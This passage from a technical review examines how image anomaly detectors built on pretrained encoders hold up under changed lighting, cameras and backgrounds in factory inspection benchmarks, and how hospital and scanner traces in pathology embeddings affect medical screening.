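None of these encoders belongs to the DINOv2 or DINOv3 families that many current inspection systems use. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extended Ming's distinction between the two kinds of out-of-distribution input to a range of frozen pretrained encoders, but still described the effect of spurious correlations on out-of-distribution detection as underexplored.

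### Changing one colour in skin images

An average can hide large changes in accuracy on individual classes. In *From What to How* (2025), researchers trained a linear classifier on embeddings from a CLIP-based model for skin lesions to separate melanoma from other lesions. An analysis of the embeddings suggested that red or pink backgrounds influenced the result, so they altered the red colouring in the test images. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

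The share of melanomas that the classifier missed doubled, from about 20% to 40%, but the average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, a drop that could easily be mistaken for noise. The classifier was supervised, but the same recolouring would show how many of an anomaly detector's decisions depend on redness, if researchers count misses and false alarms separately.

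## Factory inspection under changed light, cameras and backgrounds

Most of the tests described so far digitally altered existing photographs. A fading lamp or a shifted camera changes an image in more complicated ways, because highlights and shadows move and a shallow scratch can disappear. Several groups have therefore photographed real parts under different light, against different backgrounds or from different angles. Detectors usually do worse on these benchmarks, but it is hard to infer the cause from the size of the drop.

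### The same parts under different light

MVTec AD has become so easy that the leading detectors often differ by less than a percentage point, which makes good detectors hard to tell apart. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck et al., 2025) therefore introduced a harder successor with eight inspection tasks and more than 8,000 high-resolution images. The products are cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some objects are transparent or overlap, some defects are extremely small, and defect-free items can differ widely from one another. None of the detectors evaluated reached an average AU-PRO of 60%.

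Each scene appears under at least four lighting conditions, which *SuperAD* (2025) lists as regular light, too little, too much, and light from additional sources. The training images need not include all of them. MVTec provides one test set under regular light and another with the same scenes under varied light. It keeps the correct answers for both sets secret and scores submissions on its own server. Because the parts and their defects are the same in both sets, any difference in performance comes from the light.

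The table compares PatchCore with two other detectors on these two sets. EfficientAD combines a small student–teacher detector with an autoencoder. INP-Former reconstructs the features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder using a few "prototypes", summaries of normal appearance that it extracts from the test image. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) measured the INP-Former results in *Reproducing INP-Former* and took the others from the journal version of the MVTec AD 2 paper. All figures are AU-PRO with a false positive limit of 5% of pixels, because Heckler-Kram and colleagues consider the usual 30% too lenient for inspection. The last column gives the loss as a share of the result under regular light.

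| Detector | Image width (pixels) | Regular light | Varied light | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 256 | 28.8% | 26.0% | 2.8 | 10% |
| EfficientAD | 256 | 30.8% | 19.2% | 11.6 | 38% |
| PatchCore | 512 | 41.9% | 35.8% | 6.1 | 15% |
| EfficientAD | 512 | 40.0% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 37% |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 392 | 37.14% | 33.98% | 3.16 | 9% |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 392 | 34.51% | 28.46% | 6.05 | 18% |

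At the lower resolution, PatchCore lost less than 3 points and EfficientAD lost more than 11. At the higher resolution, PatchCore's loss doubled to about 6 points, while EfficientAD lost nearly 15. PatchCore is therefore less robust than the low-resolution result suggests. The two detectors did about equally well under regular light, so the comparison is fair. This is strong evidence that a frozen pretrained embedding can be the more robust choice, and it counts against any general claim that such embeddings make detectors fragile.

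The advantage doesn't extend to every detector that uses a pretrained encoder. According to *SuperAD*, varied light reduced the AU-PRO of MSFlow, a normalizing-flow detector, by 51.1%. EfficientAD's student–teacher branch normally relies on a pretrained network too. The difference may therefore come from how a detector uses the embedding. If the lighting hardly varied in training, a fitted distribution can magnify a change in it, as the Mahalanobis distance can, while PatchCore measures plain distances. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it on these images.

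PatchCore is robust to the lighting changes in MVTec AD 2, but not to every kind of change. *Robust Distribution Alignment*, a 2025 study, compared detectors on test images with four artificial corruptions, including defocus blur. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 98.8% to 81.1% on MVTec AD and from 90.4% to 62.3% on Real-IAD, another industrial dataset. The most harmful corruption lowered its AUROC to 60.9% on MVTec AD and to chance level on Real-IAD.

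### How much of the difficulty comes from the light

INP-Former, with its default of six prototypes, had an image-level AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2. Changed light explains little of this gap, because the AUROC was only 68.2% even under regular light. Most of the difficulty comes from the products and their defects.

Liang and Osorio Rivera also separated the public results by lighting condition. Overexposure hardly changed them, while underexposure lowered the six-prototype version's AUROC by 4.0 points. Under another lighting change, this version lost only 1.7 points of AUROC but 9.3 points of AU-PRO, while the one-prototype version lost 5.1 points of AUROC and 4.3 points of AU-PRO. A detector can therefore remain fairly good at ranking images while getting much worse at locating defects, or the other way round. These figures come from a single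 training run, with only 15 defective and 4 to 12 sound images per product and condition, so the smaller differences may be noise.

In the six-prototype results, scores may also have shifted with the light. AUROC was between 64.2% and 69.3% within each of the four conditions that cover all eight products, and 63.4% when images from all conditions were ranked together. A lower combined figure would be expected if some lights raise the scores of both sound and defective items, as in the earlier two-lamp example. But the difference is small, and the combined figure also includes conditions that cover fewer products.

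### Blades, packets and textured backgrounds

AeBAD-S contains photographs of aero-engine blades whose background, lighting or viewpoint differs between training and test. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) reports 521 normal training images and 1,639 test images. Of the test images, 490 show sound blades and 1,149 show blades with damage such as fractures and grooves.

*SPARC* (2026) notes that PatchCore's AUROC is 99.1% on MVTec AD but only 71.0% on AeBAD-S. This 28-point gap can't be attributed to the changed conditions alone, since damaged blades may be harder to detect than broken bottles, and *SPARC* gives the same warning about comparing datasets. Comparisons within AeBAD-S are better evidence because the product stays the same, and *SPARC* reports that they confirm a substantial drop when the viewpoint changes.

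*Robust AD* (2025) introduced the RobustAD dataset, which contains photographs of metal parts, circuit boards and piles of packets. The researchers made controlled changes to conditions such as lighting, object position and background clutter when taking the photographs, because they think artificial image alterations often fail to capture real variation. With larger images, GNL, a detector that adapts to the test images, outperformed PatchCore on circuit boards but not on packets. The researchers attribute part of the benefit of larger images to the very small defects on the metal parts and circuit boards.

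Their measure, the "Average Relative Drop", expresses the loss under new conditions relative to performance under the training conditions:

relative drop = (performance in training conditions − performance in new conditions) / performance in training conditions

A drop from 90% to 72%, for example, is a relative drop of 20%. Relative drops are easy for a factory to interpret, but they can make a failure look mild when the measure is AUROC. A detector whose AUROC falls from 90% to chance level (50%) has a relative drop of only 44%. AUROC also combines missed defects and false alarms in one number.

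*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures and kept the parts, defects and data splits the same. Performance dropped by 1.7 to 16 points, depending on the detector, and the ranking of detectors sometimes changed. The noise from the textures was most noticeable in the corners of the image, where there was usually no part. This was again a computer simulation, although people checked the outlines used to cut out the parts.

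### Twelve views and ten kinds of light

Another kind of benchmark includes all the variation in the training set. To build M2AD, described in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) photographed 999 specimens from ten categories, including dice, teapots and motors. They rotated each specimen on a turntable in 30-degree steps and used five lamps to create ten lighting conditions for each of the twelve views. This gave 120 images per specimen, or 119,880 in total.

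Dinomaly, which reconstructs DINOv2 features, had an AUROC of 99.6% on MVTec AD but 81.3% on single M2AD images. The other four detectors ranged from 60.5% to 78.8%. INP-Former also uses DINOv2 but reached 67.3%, so the encoder alone doesn't determine the result.

The detectors had seen every view and kind of light during training, so these drops do not measure robustness to unfamiliar conditions. Cao and colleagues suggest that the detectors could not separate subtle defects from such varied normal images. This agrees with the earlier theory that irrelevant variation among normal items makes an anomaly harder to find. However, M2AD also differs from MVTec AD in its products and defects, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from those of varied views and light.

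Some of the images were difficult. Cao and colleagues trained supervised networks on labelled defects and kept only the images in which a network could locate the defect with reasonable confidence, which excluded about a quarter of the images of defective specimens. A scratch that is visible when lit from one side may be invisible when lit from another, and even a detector that used no shortcut would then miss it.

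Shrinking the images to 256 × 256 pixels also made defects harder to see, since some then covered only four pixels. In a related test, the researchers combined the ten images taken from each view under different lights. Doubling the width of Dinomaly's input from 224 to 448 pixels raised its AUROC from 83.0% to 88.3%, so lost detail caused at least part of the low performance.

### Finding the cause of a drop

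Performance can fall because the detector relied on a shortcut, because it responds to harmless changes, because the old threshold no longer suits the new scores, or because the new images show the defects less clearly. More than one cause may apply. In the earlier factory example, cleaner images exposed a shortcut, but a lower threshold would have solved the problem.

An engineer could separate these causes by photographing the same defect-free and defective parts under the old and new light, then running several comparisons.

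| Comparison | Informative result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test under the new light with the old detector and threshold | False alarms increase, but no extra defects are missed | Sensitivity to the light |
| Repeat the test with a threshold based on sound parts under the new light | Errors return to their old level | The old threshold did not transfer |
| Build and test a new detector under the new light | It still misses many defects | The images are harder |
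| Remove the suspected nuisance factor, with the defect and threshold unchanged | The old detector misses defects that it used to catch | A shortcut |

The last comparison needs care because new light can make defects harder to see as well as changing the nuisance factor. If a detector built under the new light finds these defects easily, reduced visibility is less likely to explain the result. Researchers should also report individual scores, which show whether the scores of sound and defective items shifted together.

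Existing benchmarks cover parts of this design. MVTec AD 2 shows the same scenes under regular and varied light. *VID-AD* (2026) photographs ten scenarios under five conditions, including low light, blur and distracting backgrounds, and supplies about 50 normal training images for each combination. Each detector is trained and tested under the same condition, so a low score points to harder images or more distracting content rather than a shift after training. *ShiftSplit-AD* alters only the normal test images in one experiment, which isolates the shift's tendency to cause false alarms, and alters both normal and anomalous test images in another.

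Simulating these changes can introduce artifacts that affect the results. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* applied ten increasingly strong distortions to photographs of magnetic tiles and let the detectors learn from each step. Even so, every detector fell to chance level when the distortions rotated, shifted or warped the image. These distortions left empty areas at the image edges, which software filled with padding. The padding dominated the pixel scores, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a camera slips out of position.

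A correct alarm and a heatmap that overlaps the defect may not show that the detector found the defect. Deng (2026) tested this in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* by comparing each heatmap with the outlines of defects from other images. The images came from ISP-AD, a dataset of real production defects photographed with three optical techniques.

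With one of these techniques, a DINOv2 memory bank raised an alarm and marked the defect in 68.7% of the images with small defects. When Deng used outlines from other images, the figure was still 68.0%, so the overlap was not evidence that the detector responded to the defect in that image. The same was broadly true in eight of the nine combinations of detector and technique. On magnetic tiles, by contrast, WideResNet-50 marked the correct outline in 26.0% of images and an outline from another image in 5.8%. Similar figures for correct and swapped outlines do not prove that a detector uses a shortcut, because they can also occur when defects tend to appear in the same place across images.

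### Results on parts from production

The benchmarks above vary the conditions on purpose. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025), a study by the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel, instead examines how detectors perform on images from production. It compares eight detectors on eight datasets, several of which contain defects from real production.

Baitieva and colleagues also avoided two common practices that lead to over-optimistic results. One is choosing when to stop training by looking at the test results, which fits the model to the test. The other is cropping the edges of each image, which can remove false alarms in the background but would also hide a defect near the edge.

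Because AUROC does not account for how much more a missed defect costs than a false alarm, they also measured the share of good parts that a detector passes at the threshold where it misses 2% of the bad ones. The table shows this share for PatchCore on five datasets. All contain production defects, although some VIADUCT images show only imitations.

| Dataset | AUROC | Good parts passed when 2% of bad parts are missed |
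|---|---|---|
| BTAD | 95.5% | 67.3% |
| MPDD | 94.9% | 66.1% |
| SensumSODF (pills) | 93.2% | 45.0% |
| VAD | 88.0% | 16.5% |
| VIADUCT, 12 categories | 86.5% | 49.6% |

On VAD, which has more than 20 types of defect, PatchCore would send more than four out of five good parts to a human inspector despite an AUROC of 88.0%. No detector in the study passed more than 28% of the good parts on this dataset. AUROC is also misleading for comparing datasets, since PatchCore had a lower AUROC on VIADUCT than on SensumSODF but passed slightly more good parts.

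These figures show how difficult production images can be, but not how much a shortcut contributed to the errors. They also depend on a threshold chosen using labelled defects, which a newly installed system usually lacks.

In a separate test, described in the supplement to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva and colleagues simulated drift by applying one or two random changes to each test image, such as blur, noise, colour changes, shadows or a different camera position. They say PatchCore is more robust to drift but less effective for small defects because it uses the second and third blocks of WideResNet. This may help explain its small drop in performance on MVTec AD 2, where many defects were hard to detect even under regular light.

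### What calibration guarantees

A factory needs a threshold as well as a good ranking, and *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025) lists threshold estimation among the practical problems that researchers have not yet sufficiently addressed. Deng follows the usual practice of setting the threshold from held-out normal images, but adds a statistical guarantee. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution.

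The simplest version uses the highest of m scores as the threshold. Suppose the engineer wants a false-alarm rate of at most α. The threshold is too low only if all m images happened to avoid the highest-scoring share α of normal images, which has a probability of

(1 − α)^m

For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05. With 150 images, the lowest false-alarm rate the engineer can guarantee is 1.98%. A limit of 1% requires at least 299 images, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995. A strict guarantee can require more images for calibration than for building the detector.

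With a looser limit, the threshold can be lower than the highest score. For a limit of 10%, Deng used the ninth-highest of 150 scores, which gives a confidence of about 97%. On other normal images from ISP-AD, the average false-alarm rate was below the 10% limit, at 4.8% to 6.8% depending on the detector and the optical technique.

Deng repeated the procedure on three different splits of the data for the DINOv2 detector, which had an average AUROC of 97.4%. AUROC varied by only about 0.6 points, but the share of small defects the detector caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. There were only 33 small defects, and the random choice of normal images clearly had a large effect on the threshold or the memory bank.

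The guarantee assumes that the calibration images are independent and that later normal images come from the same distribution. Deng states that it does not cover domain shift or dependence within a batch. A thousand photographs taken during one shift with one lamp may therefore provide much less information than a thousand independent photographs, and none about a lamp the factory installs next month.

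Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms. If cleaner images lower all the anomaly scores, the false-alarm rate stays within its limit, but the detector starts to miss defects.

### Errors that nobody notices

On a production line, a false alarm stops a sound part or sends it to a person, who soon sees that nothing is wrong. A defective part that the detector misses is packed with the sound ones, and the defect may go unnoticed until a customer complains or the product breaks.

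In a simulation, Kauffmann and colleagues found that the false negative rate of D2Neighbors, a pixel-distance detector, rose from 4% to 26% when they changed the method of shrinking the images. If a factory made 100,000 parts and 1% were defective, the detector would miss 40 of the 1,000 defective parts at the lower rate and 260 at the higher one. This example shows the scale of the problem, but it does not predict how a detector built on pretrained embeddings would perform in a factory.

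Suppose also that the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% as the scores drop. These rates are invented to show how this might look to the staff.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts caught | 960 | 740 |
| Sound parts flagged | 4,950 | 990 |
| Total flagged | 5,910 | 1,730 |
| Defective parts missed | 40 | 260 |

The factory now ships 220 more defective parts, but the change looks like an improvement because the inspection station rejects far fewer parts and a larger share of its rejects are defective. A lamp that raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% would instead add 4,950 false alarms, and the staff would probably investigate within hours.

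Baitieva and colleagues write that new methods often fail in production. But the figures in their comparison and in the other studies described here come from benchmark images and simulations, not from records of defective products that reached customers, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a shortcut has caused such a failure in a working factory.

Checking passed parts by hand is a slow way to discover the problem. In the example, an inspector checking 1,000 of them would find an average of 0.4 missed defects before the change and 2.6 after it. Running 100 known defective parts through the system would reveal the problem more clearly, with about 4 misses before the change and 26 after, provided that their defects resemble those the line produces. The factory can also record the typical anomaly score each day. Since 99% of the parts are sound, a sudden drop in that score would be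 a reason to test the known defective parts again, even if nobody has complained.

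## Medical screening and the traces hospitals leave in embeddings

A factory controls its own cameras and lamps, but a medical screening tool may have to process images from dozens of hospitals, each with its own equipment and procedures. Most of the evidence on how these differences affect embeddings comes from pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. Several companies and universities have trained encoders on millions of tissue images, and researchers have measured how strongly their embeddings reflect which hospital an image came from.

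### How a laboratory marks its slides

A laboratory cuts a biopsy into thin sections, stains them with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin, and scans the glass slide. The dyes and staining protocol affect the colours of the image, and the scanner's optics, resolution, image compression and processing software also affect how it looks, though none of these factors is related to whether the patient is ill.

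The public dataset *PLISM* helps measure how far these differences move an embedding. It contains 46 types of human tissue, stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven scanners, with images aligned so that the same region can be compared across conditions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested whether seven pathology encoders could match a region to its counterpart among 256 candidates. When only the scanner changed, the nearest embedding was the correct match in 75% to 98% of cases, depending on the encoder. When the stain changed, this fell to between 56% and 83%. Part of that drop reflects real differences in the tissue, because each stain needs its own slice and neighbouring slices don't contain exactly the same cells.

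Embeddings can separate medical images more by scanner than by disease. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) examined how the encoder Phikon-v2 arranges Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Images from the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed a single cloud, while the other two hospitals each had a different scanner and formed separate clouds. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 a perfect match, the clusters agreed with the hospitals at 0.46 and with the presence of cancer at 0.00.

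A nearest-neighbour detector is vulnerable to hospital traces because it scores an image only by its embedding's distance from stored examples. Suppose its memory bank holds healthy tissue from hospital A. A tumour moves an embedding by a distance of 2, and hospital B's stain and scanner move it by 3 in a perpendicular direction. The detector would then score healthy tissue from hospital B as more anomalous than a tumour from hospital A.

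| Patch | Distance to the bank |
|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital A | 0 |
| Tumour, hospital A | 2 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 3 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 3.6 |

A threshold of 1 detects both tumours but also flags every healthy patch from hospital B. Raising the threshold to 3.3 avoids those false positives but misses the tumour at hospital A. Within each hospital, the tumour scores higher than every healthy patch, so the AUROC would be 100% if computed separately for each hospital.

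### The Robustness Index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a simple measure of which influence dominates. For every image patch, they find the k nearest neighbours in the embedding and count how many share its disease and how many share its hospital. The Robustness Index is the ratio of the two totals:

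R_k = (neighbours with the same disease) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

The index uses k = 50 neighbours and measures closeness by the angle between embeddings. As a smaller example, suppose a breast-cancer patch from hospital A has five neighbours: two breast-cancer patches from A, one from B, and a colon and a liver patch from A. Three neighbours share its disease and four share its hospital, so the index is 3/4, or 0.75. If a breast-cancer patch from B replaced the colon patch, the index would be 4/3, or 1.33.

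In a dataset with few hospitals, even an ideal embedding, which carries no information about the hospital, would have a finite index, because some neighbours would come from the same hospital by chance. De Jong and colleagues write that its index would tend to infinity, but in their data, with three to five hospitals per cancer type, it would be about 4.

The data were 2,000 patches covering five cancer types at five hospitals. Of the ten encoders tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings predicted the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

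When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. With five hospitals, 20% of them would come from the patch's own hospital by chance. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from that hospital in more than 95% of cases. This is strong evidence that hospital information in the embedding caused many of the errors.

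But the five cancers came from five different organs, so the test compares differences between hospitals with differences between organs, such as breast and colon. A screening tool has to separate healthy from diseased tissue in the same organ, which may be harder.

### Twenty encoders and 34 hospitals

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work into PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. They found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders they tested. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026.

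PathoROB also calculates the index differently. It ignores neighbours that share both disease and hospital, because these reveal nothing about which of the two matters more. It counts SO neighbours (same disease, other hospital) and OS neighbours (other disease, same hospital):

index = SO / (SO + OS)

This version runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences balance at 0.5. In the example with five neighbours, the first case has one SO and two OS neighbours, which gives 0.33, and the second gives 0.67. The old and new values are not comparable, although for the same neighbours, a value above 1 on the old scale always corresponds to one above 0.5 on the new scale.

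According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, the 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). BIFOLD reports that encoders trained on images with text reports were also among the best. The hospital could still be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy.

BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. This is a supervised shortcut, like the PubMedCLIP classifier's use of printed text on X-rays. Correcting the stain colours and the embeddings afterwards made such errors rarer but did not eliminate them.

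### A margin for each sample

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) points out that PathoROB's index can rest on a small part of the data. On Camelyon, the nearest neighbours of most patches all share the patch's disease status and hospital. The first informative neighbour typically appears at about rank 149, but the index used only the first 11 neighbours in the paper's comparison. As a result, only 10% to 46% of the patches contribute, and the encoder affects which patches these are.

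Their alternative, CRoMa, finds each patch's five nearest SO and five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are. It then compares the two average distances to produce a margin between −1 and 1. The margin is positive if matching tissue from other hospitals is closer, and negative if different tissue from the same hospital is closer. Every patch gets a value, so vulnerable groups are no longer hidden in an average.

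The table shows some of their results on Camelyon, where the task is to tell tumour from normal tissue. The first two columns give the balanced accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. DINOv2-B was trained on everyday photographs, and the other models on tissue images.

| Encoder | Tumour recognised | Hospital recognised | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
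| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Hibou-L and CONCH recognise tumours equally well but are at opposite ends of the robustness ranking, so accuracy on a familiar mix of hospitals is a poor guide to robustness. Thirteen of the 20 pathology encoders had a positive median, but all 13 still had a group of patches for which the hospital dominated. The same was true on two other datasets, where the medians were higher. DINOv2-B, which belongs to a family that many anomaly detectors use, ranked in the middle. Training on photographs did not make it unusually robust or vulnerable to hospital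 traces, although it recognised tumours less well than the pathology encoders did.

CRoMa resembles anomaly detection more closely than the index does. For a healthy patch from hospital A, the SO neighbours are healthy patches from other hospitals and the OS neighbours are tumours from A. A negative margin means the tumours lie closer, as in the earlier table, where a healthy patch from B scored higher than a tumour from A. The share of negative margins is still not a detector's error rate, because it includes margins measured from tumour patches and because a memory bank contains many healthy patches that a test patch could match.

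### Fine-tuning the encoders

One remedy for industrial detectors removes nuisance directions from a finished embedding, but pathology researchers have recently tried to change the encoder itself. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten encoders and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows that index and two measures of usefulness: how well a simple classifier sorts tissue patches (the THUNDER benchmark) and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as tumour grading and survival prediction (Patho-Bench).

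| Encoder | PathoROB index | Patch classification | Slide-level tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 86.3 → 85.5 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 84.4 → 84.6 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 83.7 → 84.0 | 54.4 → 56.8 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 85.1 → 85.3 | 54.0 → 55.8 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 84.8 → 85.1 | 55.4 → 56.8 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 → 0.875 | 82.7 → 82.4 | 56.2 → 57.1 |
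| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 82.4 → 83.0 | 54.5 → 56.7 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 83.5 → 82.4 | 56.7 → 56.9 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 79.3 → 80.7 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 80.2 → 79.8 | 53.3 → 55.0 |

Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off, which is true of the averages, but patch classification got slightly worse for four encoders, by up to 1.1 points. Their headline 43% gain in overall performance seems to reflect positions in a ranking, since the scores rose by only a few points. Phikon remained weak even after fine-tuning, with an index of 0.244 on Camelyon. Phikon-v2 changed most visibly. After fine-tuning, its clusters on Camelyon agreed with the presence of cancer at 0.67 and with the hospital at 0.01, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning.

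As of September 2026 Waiv had released two of the fine-tuned encoders but not the recipe, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*. That paper presents an open method, SPECTRA, which trains small add-on modules with under 5% of the encoder's parameters. In each step it takes 900 regions of tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. For a region seen under the first combination, the encoder must pick out the same region among all 900 under the second. Leaving out some weights for similar tissue, the loss is

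L = −log [exp(s_match / 0.07) / Σ_j exp(s_j / 0.07)]

Here s_j is the cosine similarity to candidate j. If the right region has a similarity of 0.8 and all the others 0.5, the fraction in brackets is 7%. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.3 instead, the fraction rises to 85% and the loss drops from 2.6 to 0.16. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the encoder can't use either to find the match.

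SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven encoders tested, by between 0.048 (Virchow2) and 0.366 (Phikon-v2). These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. On one of the three PathoROB datasets, however, slightly fewer neighbours shared a patch's disease than before, and for several encoders a classifier's confidence matched its accuracy slightly less well. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a similar add-on with strongly altered images and also found fewer traces of the source dataset.

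Some encoders may need less correction than the index suggests. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* varied the staining and scanning of soft-tissue tumours under controlled conditions. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN performed well despite these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with other stains. A memory bank only stores the embeddings of such slides, so it cannot learn from them which differences to ignore, as a supervised classifier can.

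### Anomaly detectors at unfamiliar hospitals

All the pathology results so far concern embeddings and classifiers trained on them. Neither fine-tuning study used its encoders in an anomaly detector. Only a few studies offer evidence on whether hospital traces in the embeddings cause false alarms or missed disease in such a detector.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Normal and Abnormal Pathology Knowledge-Augmented Vision-Language Model for Anomaly Detection in Pathology*, built detectors from 643 normal slides of lymph nodes near the stomach, collected at two Korean hospitals. They tested them on other slides from the same hospitals and on Camelyon16, which has slides from breast-cancer patients, 80 normal and 49 with metastases (cancer that has spread). Their own detector, Ano-NAViLa, uses a frozen CONCH encoder and compares each image with lists of medical terms for normal and abnormal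 tissue. The table gives AUROC per slide, with each slide scored by its highest-scoring patch. The last column leaves out Camelyon16 slides whose metastases are all small.

| Detector | Same hospitals | Camelyon16 | Camelyon16, large metastases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ano-NAViLa | 99.7% | 85.9% | 98.6% |
| STFPM (student–teacher) | 97.8% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| CFA (adapted features) | 96.7% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
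| FastFlow (normalizing flow) | 93.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| EfficientAD | 87.7% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| AnomalyCLIP | 73.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% |

Every detector's score dropped at the new hospital, but the last column is the fairer comparison because most of the Korean slides with cancer contained large metastases. Ano-NAViLa lost only about one point there, so small metastases, rather than the new hospital, explain most of its drop. STFPM, CFA and FastFlow still lost about 20 points.

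CONCH shared the highest median margin in Grisi's comparison, which fits Ano-NAViLa's good result. But the encoder can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC for large metastases fell to 89.4% when Song and colleagues removed the medical terms and kept only the image embedding. The organ changed along with the hospital, from stomach to breast, so the other detectors' drops in performance may partly reflect real differences in tissue.

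The study doesn't report the false-alarm rate at a threshold set in Korea, so it is unclear whether the new hospital raised all the scores, as hospital B did in the example. In the heatmaps, the weaker detectors often highlighted only the borders of metastases and normal tissue, so both kinds of error seem likely.

In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) tested whether detectors miss more disease when scans come from an unfamiliar scanner. They trained detectors on nearly 3,000 brain scans of healthy people from six MRI scanners. Four of the detectors, including PatchCore, used encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers then compared stroke patients scanned on the training scanners with patients scanned on other scanners, matched for the amount of damaged tissue. For three of the four detectors, the overlap between marked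 and true damage did not fall significantly on the unfamiliar scanners. It did for the fourth, FAE, which compares feature maps much as if they were images. The researchers suspect that this makes FAE inherit the scanner's characteristics.

That is encouraging for detectors built on pretrained embeddings, especially since most of the methods that reconstruct the scan itself did get worse. But each comparison involved only 34 to 79 patients per group, so it might not have detected a moderate loss in performance. The embedding-based detectors were also poor at finding small lesions on any scanner, so their performance had less room to fall.

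False alarms were less stable, and with the threshold fixed in advance, the share of healthy brain tissue that the detectors marked as abnormal differed widely among three groups of healthy people. It was lowest in a group whose scans resembled the training data and generally highest for 139 scans from older or weaker 1.5-tesla machines, which were rare in training. PatchCore's rate was fairly low overall but also varied considerably between groups. The scanner is one possible cause, but the groups may also have differed in age and sex, and all the detectors marked more healthy tissue as abnormal in older people and in men.

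On this evidence, healthy scans from a new site are more likely to raise false alarms, though detectors may still find large lesions. Collecting more of the same kind of scan probably won't help, because most detectors performed almost as well when Frotscher and colleagues trained them on only 92 people instead of nearly 3,000. They did not test adding a few scans from many more scanners.

Newer medical detectors use DINO encoders. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (Schulthess and Konukoglu, 2025) replaces the memory bank with a set of cluster centres, which at least halves the computing time. *HiMatch-AD* (Huo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) matches DINOv3 embeddings with similar normal scans and reports better results than earlier methods on brain, liver and retina images. These results show that encoders trained on photographs capture useful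 medical information, but a benchmark average can't separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner.

### What this means for screening

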